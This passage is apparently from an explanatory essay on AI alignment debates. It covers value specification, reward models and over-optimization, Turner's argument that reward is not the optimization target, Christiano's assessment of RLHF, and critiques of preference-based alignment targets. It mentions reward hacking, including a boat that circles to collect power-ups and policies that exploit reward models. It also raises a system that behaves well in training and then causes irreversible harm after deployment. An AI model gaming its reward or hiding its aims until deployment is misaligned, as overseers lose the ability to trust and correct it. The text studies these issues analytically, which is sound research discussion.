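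Another argument in the thread is that a better model helps only if it shortens the description of human values by more than it shortens the descriptions of competing goals. A model with a rich picture of the world needs only a short description to identify human values, perhaps a single line of code that asks a language model what is good. But it also needs only a short description to identify other goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human values take 100 bits to identify and "get high ratings" takes 60, and that a better model lowers these to 50 and 10. If training favours simpler goals, halving the odds for each extra bit, the odds against human values are 2^40 to 1 in both cases.

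Several commenters doubted that prediction and preference are clearly separate in a language model. One pointed out that GPT-4 does useful work by predicting a good answer, so it is hard to distinguish predicting what people want from fulfilling it. People, too, acquire moral habits partly by learning to predict how others will react. Another commenter asked what evidence about GPT-4's internal workings justifies the claim that it only predicts.

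### What reward models say about the dispute

Another commenter, Stephen McAleese, pointed out that a reward model is the kind of function Barnett has in mind. A reward model built on a language model starts with whatever the language model has learned, which makes it hard to separate what is in the predictions from what is in the preferences.

The evidence from reward models favours Barnett on ordinary judgements. InstructGPT's reward model predicted labelers' choices about as well as labelers agreed with one another, and nobody had to write down a definition of a good answer. However, Barnett also describes the specification problem as finding a function that can be optimized safely, and over-optimization is evidence against him on that point. Larger models delay over-optimization, so Barnett could reasonably expect further improvement, but human-level accuracy on average has not been enough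 to prevent it.

We learn much less about caring from these experiments. A policy that exploits a reward model has learned behaviour that earns reward, which is compatible with several accounts of what the policy is aiming at, if anything.

Barnett's view would gain support if a policy could train very hard against a language model's judgements and people still approved of the results after a thorough investigation. MIRI's view would gain support if systems reliably explained why an action was wrong and then took it whenever doing so helped them finish a task. At Barnett's request, Soares offered a different test, predicting that the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would not independently come up with indirect solutions when asked what a superintelligent machine should do.

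A related experiment tests whether a model generalizes a value or a surface preference. For example, a user always chooses answers that are both honest and formal, and the model then has to choose between an honest, casual answer and a dishonest, formal one. In tests like this, nine widely used language models mostly followed the surface preference, and larger models weren't reliably better. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped, which suggests that they could often recognise the value but didn't apply it unless told to. This result partly supports both sides of the argument.

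Neither side changed its position much. A colleague of Yudkowsky's acknowledged that they hadn't expected systems as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this had led them to update some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares kept their main position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that training a system to behave well doesn't determine what it will pursue.

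### Does a policy want its reward?

Much of this argument assumes that a policy trained on a reward will try to get that reward. Alex Turner questioned this assumption in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward shapes a network, but that the trained policy will not generally have reward as its goal.

The mathematics of training shows what he means. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change to the weights after an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

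A × ∇ log π(y|x)

where A is the advantage (how much better the reward was than average) and the second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. The reward only sets the size and sign of the step. The policy never receives it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent it.

Suppose a robot's owner presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever calculations led it to put the rubbish there. The robot may come to pursue tidy floors, or follow a fixed routine, without pursuing button presses. It could learn to press the button if it happened to do so during training and was rewarded, but a robot that pursues tidy floors might never try.

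If Turner is right, a reward model doesn't have to match human values exactly, because the policy won't necessarily adopt it as a goal. The reward model matters because of the behaviour it reinforces during training. By the same argument, a perfect reward model wouldn't guarantee a policy with good goals.

Critics replied that reward may still become the goal in practice. A policy that understands how its training works and aims at high scores would do well on every task, including those where a routine fails. Training could therefore favour it over policies with narrower habits, and more capable policies would be more likely to behave this way. The formula permits either outcome.

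Turner's argument doesn't make reward hacking less of a problem. A boat that circles to collect power-ups loses the race whether or not it has learned to pursue points as a goal. The argument also doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling or to the vault, where software directly searches for the output with the highest score, so errors in the reward model matter whatever goals the network has learned.

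### What RLHF was supposed to achieve

Christiano assessed his own line of work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (blog post, January 2023). He had never expected the simple version of RLHF to be enough for very capable systems. People would struggle to evaluate the consequences of those systems' actions, and a system might behave well during training and then cause irreversible harm before anyone could correct it.

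Christiano defended the research on RLHF as a necessary first step. Around 2017, many researchers thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. The proposed remedies, such as amplification, also train systems on expensive judgements, and nobody could try them until the basic method worked. The main charge against him was that RLHF had sped up the commercial race by making language models more useful. He accepted this as a downside but thought the benefits were larger.

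In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued that better engineering might solve some problems with RLHF, such as careless labelers, but that others need a different approach: people can't judge performance well on difficult tasks, and a single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. They also noted that a policy can behave badly after deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct. They recommended using RLHF as one safeguard among several.

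Much of this matches what Christiano, and even MIRI, say about where the simple method stops working. The disagreement is over whether improving that method leads towards a solution.

### From values to intentions and preferences

Meanwhile, the companies that built these systems had adopted a more modest target. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a way to align language models with their users' intentions, and left open whose values a model should follow. This is close to the narrow value learning that Christiano had described years earlier.

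*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats intentions as one of six possible targets for alignment, alongside instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Their instruction is to write the plan, and their intention may be to look good at a wedding. Shown two plans, they might pick the harsher one, which is a revealed preference. With full information about the risks, they might choose a slower plan, which is their ideal preference. Their interest is to stay healthy. A value could also include concern for other people, such as a teenage daughter who might copy the diet.

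A comparison records only a revealed preference, usually a labeler's rather than the user's. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions behind learning rewards from comparisons to several fields, including economics, philosophy and control theory. People in those fields have long disputed the assumptions needed to get from a person's values to a choice, and from that choice to a numerical reward. Developers of reward models seldom state these assumptions.

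Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the target. People often have to construct a preference when asked for one, by weighing values such as honesty and kindness that may have no common scale. A labeler who picks one of two draft eulogies has to trade honesty off against kindness, and the label records the choice without the reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant would then have duties, as a doctor or teacher does, and would not aim only to please the user.

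A defender of RLHF could reply that the standards can go into the instructions for labelers or judges, so that the comparisons only teach the model how to apply them. InstructGPT's labelers had such instructions. This reply works only if somebody has chosen the standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on Zhi-Xuan's critique, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. It also warns that replacing human labelers with judgements written by language models removes one of people's opportunities to contest what a model learns.
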